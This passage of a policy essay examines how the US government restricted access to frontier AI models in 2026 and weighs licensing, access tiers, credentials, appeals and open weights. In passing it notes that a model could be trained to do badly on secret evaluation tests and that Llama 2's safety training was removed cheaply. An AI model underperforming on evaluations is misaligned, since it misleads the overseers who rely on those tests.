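Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, calls this use of the law novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, doesn't count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't have that power.

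The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order treated Canadians the same as Russians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Other companies had to check for less obvious uses of the models. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from another law firm, warned that a business could violate such an order if its internal software sent a foreign contractor's request to a controlled model.

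### Partial and general restoration

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. For a few days, these partners could use Mythos 5, while nobody else could use even Fable 5, which has more safeguards. That may have been a reasonable way to protect power grids, but it left foreign hospitals and small American companies with neither model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and Fortune (2026) reports that he described the aim as ensuring "alignment" with US interests.

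OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. O'Brien quotes the company's objection that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, says that the partner lists for both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, which may have been true in a narrow sense. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market, so refusing would have been very risky.

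The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but on 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published it. Large developers had seen it. Most open-source developers hadn't, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for its release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Applicants who can't read the criteria can't tell whether officials applied them fairly.

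### What has changed since October

The White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told developers to report incidents. In November its members discussed national standards for those reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

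On 3 December, task force members met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments mostly concern whether developers can control their own models. They don't set rules for who may use a model or give rejected applicants a way to appeal.

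The US government seems to have loosened its control over ordinary customers' access to AI models. Paying customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day, for example, although officials still help review applications for Anthropic's most sensitive cyber tier. In October, the government also withdrew its request that American developers not show unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

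### The case for state control

Millions of people can't each consent to the risk of an epidemic or a cyberattack on their hospital. A legislature can set a limit on that risk for them, and they can vote out politicians who set it badly, but they can't vote on who runs Anthropic. Hashim criticises the White House's methods but agrees that private companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy capabilities that affect national security.

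The state may also know things a developer can't find out. An intelligence agency might have recognised the military institute behind the chikungunya grant application, or known who paid for it. The state can also prosecute people instead of blocking everyone in advance. June's executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

But voters can't easily hold anyone responsible for a decision they never hear about, and they have little to judge when the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished. People abroad have no vote. Indian organisations had been discussing access to Mythos Preview but hadn't received it when the June order arrived, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. American officials had no electoral reason to care whether those organisations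 could fix their software.

The government wasn't a neutral party either. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In April the government wanted some of Anthropic's scarce computing power for itself. These interests give the company's customers a reason to want someone else to check the decision, just as a developer's interest in selling its own model does. They don't show that officials acted out of spite, and the security concern was real.

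### Improvised decisions

Hashim quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as calling the arrangement in April "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Hashim objects that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. He adds that Trump's supporters may like this much discretion now but won't if a Democrat inherits it.

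Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thought stopping this expansion did little harm but set a bad precedent. According to Mowshowitz, Chilson argued that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. A small firm that could read a published rule may not know which official to phone. Mowshowitz adds that such decisions invite corruption and that companies can't plan around them.

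Hashim and Mowshowitz would accept government review if it had clear rules, while Chilson thinks vetting models before release is a bad idea. Their shared complaint about procedure held up fairly well over the following months. The June letter at least named some statutes and explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it gave no reasons. When the threshold arrived, only a small circle could read it. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but it is much harder to defend for the criteria for choosing which companies become trusted partners.

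### Licensing on the model of drug approval

A licensing statute would replace improvised requests with a procedure. Congress would define which models need approval, and an agency would apply that definition. The developer would submit evidence of what the model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attack. The agency would repeat some of the tests and publish the reasons for its decision, which a court could review. CAISI, the US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, is an obvious candidate for the testing. Mowshowitz notes that by May five large developers had agreed to let it screen their models, but that the results had no consequences for release.

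The licence could cover the access rules as well as the model. An agency might approve Fable for everyone, with its filters, and Mythos only for users who pass a specified check. The developer would still decide on each applicant, and inspectors would audit a sample of those decisions. The agency wouldn't have to read the freelance security tester's contract itself. Reviewing every application that way would be too slow if thousands of people applied.

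Drug law also handles emergencies better than the June letter did. The FDA normally has to offer a company a hearing before it withdraws approval of a drug. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend approval at once but must then offer a prompt hearing. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That is a notable concession from a company the government had just shut down, though a large developer can afford a long approval process more easily than a new competitor.

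If the agency wrongly approves a model, the people the model harms bear the loss first. They might recover damages from the developer, but rarely from the agency, because US law mostly protects officials from being sued for damages over this kind of judgement. If the agency wrongly refuses, the developer loses sales and users lose the model's help, and nobody compensates either. Officials would therefore have the same reason to delay that FDA critics complain about. Delay also wastes more of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's, since competitors may match the model within months. A statute could let a release go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, but that would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a virus.

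### Access tiers run by independent institutes

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide who may use which systems. They propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited systems for teaching. Anyone could use them anonymously, and developers could publish the weights.
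- **AI for Exploration** covers more capable systems for research and business. Users would register, and the checks would get stricter as capability rose.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations with an approved purpose would have access, and the operator would log what they did.

An institute would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of these ratings would determine the system's tier. For example, a model of middling capability could be placed in the frontier tier because it could run for long periods and had authority to act on its own. Toh and Jain give most weight to tests of dangerous skills when rating capability, because the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide.

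They also express the rule mathematically. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloading by anyone. The regulator sets a maximum tolerable risk, R_max, and allows the largest X for which the expected risk, R, is at or below R_max. Wider access raises R by weakening control, while better safeguards lower R.

The formula includes the harm from misuse but not the harm from refusing honest users. Two restrictions that reduce risk equally would look equally good, even if one blocked ten thousand more security testers. Toh and Jain want access to be as broad as safety allows, but their rule gives the regulator no way to judge whether a small gain in safety justifies refusing more honest users. They also don't estimate R for any real model, so an institute would have to make that estimate itself, which is the hardest part.

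A larger problem is that the tiers apply to whole systems. Fable's capability would probably put it in the frontier tier, and good safeguards can widen access within a tier but can't move a system to a lower one. A patient with a question about his own tablets might lose access to the strongest public model because it can also write exploits. The freelance tester might lose access too, since the frontier tier is for organisations. It seems better to restrict particular outputs, as Wybitul proposed, and leave the rest of the model open.

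Toh and Jain don't provide for appeals or say who compensates a developer or user if an institute chooses the wrong tier. An institute's independence also has limits. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and relies on foreign companies to show it their models, a practice the US government discouraged for a time. For international rules, Toh and Jain suggest a body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Companies follow those standards because equipment that doesn't meet them can't communicate with everyone else's. A developer that ignored access tiers would have no such problem and might win customers, so a treaty or national laws would have to enforce the tiers.

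### Professional credentials

A professional body for security testers could examine their skills, check their criminal records and publish a register that every developer accepts. Testers would apply once instead of satisfying each company's rules separately. The body could also require them to file the client's signed permission for each job before any developer released attack code. Fellow testers would decide who gets access, using better evidence than a prompt or a passport provides. The body would also take complaints and could remove testers from the register if they misused a model.

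A credential would also have been better evidence of trustworthiness than nationality was in June. A Canadian tester with ten years of honest work is probably less dangerous than an American convicted of extortion, but Lutnick's order barred the Canadian.

The body could require members to carry insurance, so that a company could recover its losses if a tester damaged its website. People it wrongly excluded would bear their own losses unless its rules offered a remedy. Wrongful exclusions could be common, since established testers would have a financial reason to keep newcomers out. Good credentials also don't prevent someone from turning to crime, and the extortionist who had earned bug bounties might well have passed an exam.

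In biology, approving projects may work better than approving people. Many American research institutions already have committees that review work with altered DNA. Such a committee knows the laboratory and could confirm that a question about viral proteins belongs to an approved project. But its members usually review their own colleagues, and they would not protect against an institution that was hiding a weapons programme.

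### Independent appeal

In Britain, a customer whose bank closes her account can already complain to an outside body, the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service is free for her, and the industry funds it through levies and case fees. If she accepts the ombudsman's decision, the bank has to comply. Very small businesses can use the service too.

A similar reviewer for AI could read the tester's contract in confidence, along with the fraud signals the developer withholds from her. It would need to decide within days, because her client won't wait six months. Charging the developer a fee for each case would give it a reason to get the decision right the first time, and the reviewer could order compensation for an unreasonable refusal. If the reviewer admitted someone over the developer's objection and that person then attacked a hospital, it would be unfair to make the developer pay for the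 whole loss. A fund that all developers paid into could cover part of it.

Appeals correct only wrongful refusals. People whom a developer refuses have a reason to appeal, but people it approves don't, and the strangers endangered by a bad approval don't know about it. If appeals were the only check on a developer, it would therefore approve too many people, so an outside auditor would have to examine approvals as well.

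An industry scheme also wouldn't apply to the government. The June executive order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company that officials leave off the trusted-partner list would need a legal ground other than the order to challenge them.

### The danger of any gatekeeper

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to proposals of this kind in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee will end up restricting the full model to the companies that build it and the officials who supervise them. The more powerful the model, the greater their advantage over everyone else, and the more attractive their positions become to people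 who would abuse them. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and to let many people study the models and build defences.

Developers remain divided over this. Toh and Jain list Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as favouring open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed models at the frontier. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules on advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to hosted models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so each side is recommending a policy that suits its business. That is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show which side is right.

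Open weights have benefits that no access programme can fully reproduce. A tester can run the model on her own computer without sending a client's secrets to anyone, and an outside researcher can inspect it without asking permission. But published weights can't be recalled, and their safeguards are easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing. They also note that a US government report in 2024 found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. The report did recommend preparing to act if capabilities grew, and models have become far more capable since then.

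Even a company built around open weights may not want to publish everything. Reflection AI releases its models by default and argues that this lets outsiders find and fix problems. But under its safety framework, the company may withhold a model if severe risks couldn't be reversed after release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). It has so far given only vetted organisations access to Laser, a tool that tests cyber defences.

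Part of Howard's argument applies only to gatekeepers with something to gain from their decisions. A developer may turn away a rival, and a government may favour companies that support it. Giving the decision to a body that does not sell access, publishing its criteria and allowing appeals would reduce this problem considerably, though a later government could still weaken that body.

The rest applies to every restriction, even one administered honestly. If two hundred organisations can use Mythos and nobody else can, those organisations can find flaws in other people's systems that the owners can't. An impartial institute that drew up the same list would create the same inequality. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They think a broad middle tier and access for vetted researchers would limit the problem without removing it.

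How much the risk of concentrated power should count against a restriction depends on what would happen if everyone had the capability. If everyone can look for software flaws, defenders can use the ability as well as attackers, so wide access also provides some protection. That makes a long restriction on cyber tools hard to justify, although a short head start for defenders may still be worthwhile. But if a capability helped people make a dangerous virus, giving it to a million honest people wouldn't offset the harm from one person who misused it, because a vaccine would probably come too late. In that case, concentrated power may be the smaller danger, and Howard's argument better supports limiting the gatekeeper than having none.

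To limit the gatekeeper's power, access restrictions could expire after six months unless the gatekeeper showed publicly that the capability was still dangerous and still hard to get elsewhere. Otherwise the gatekeeper could keep restricting honest users long after open-weight models offered the same capability.
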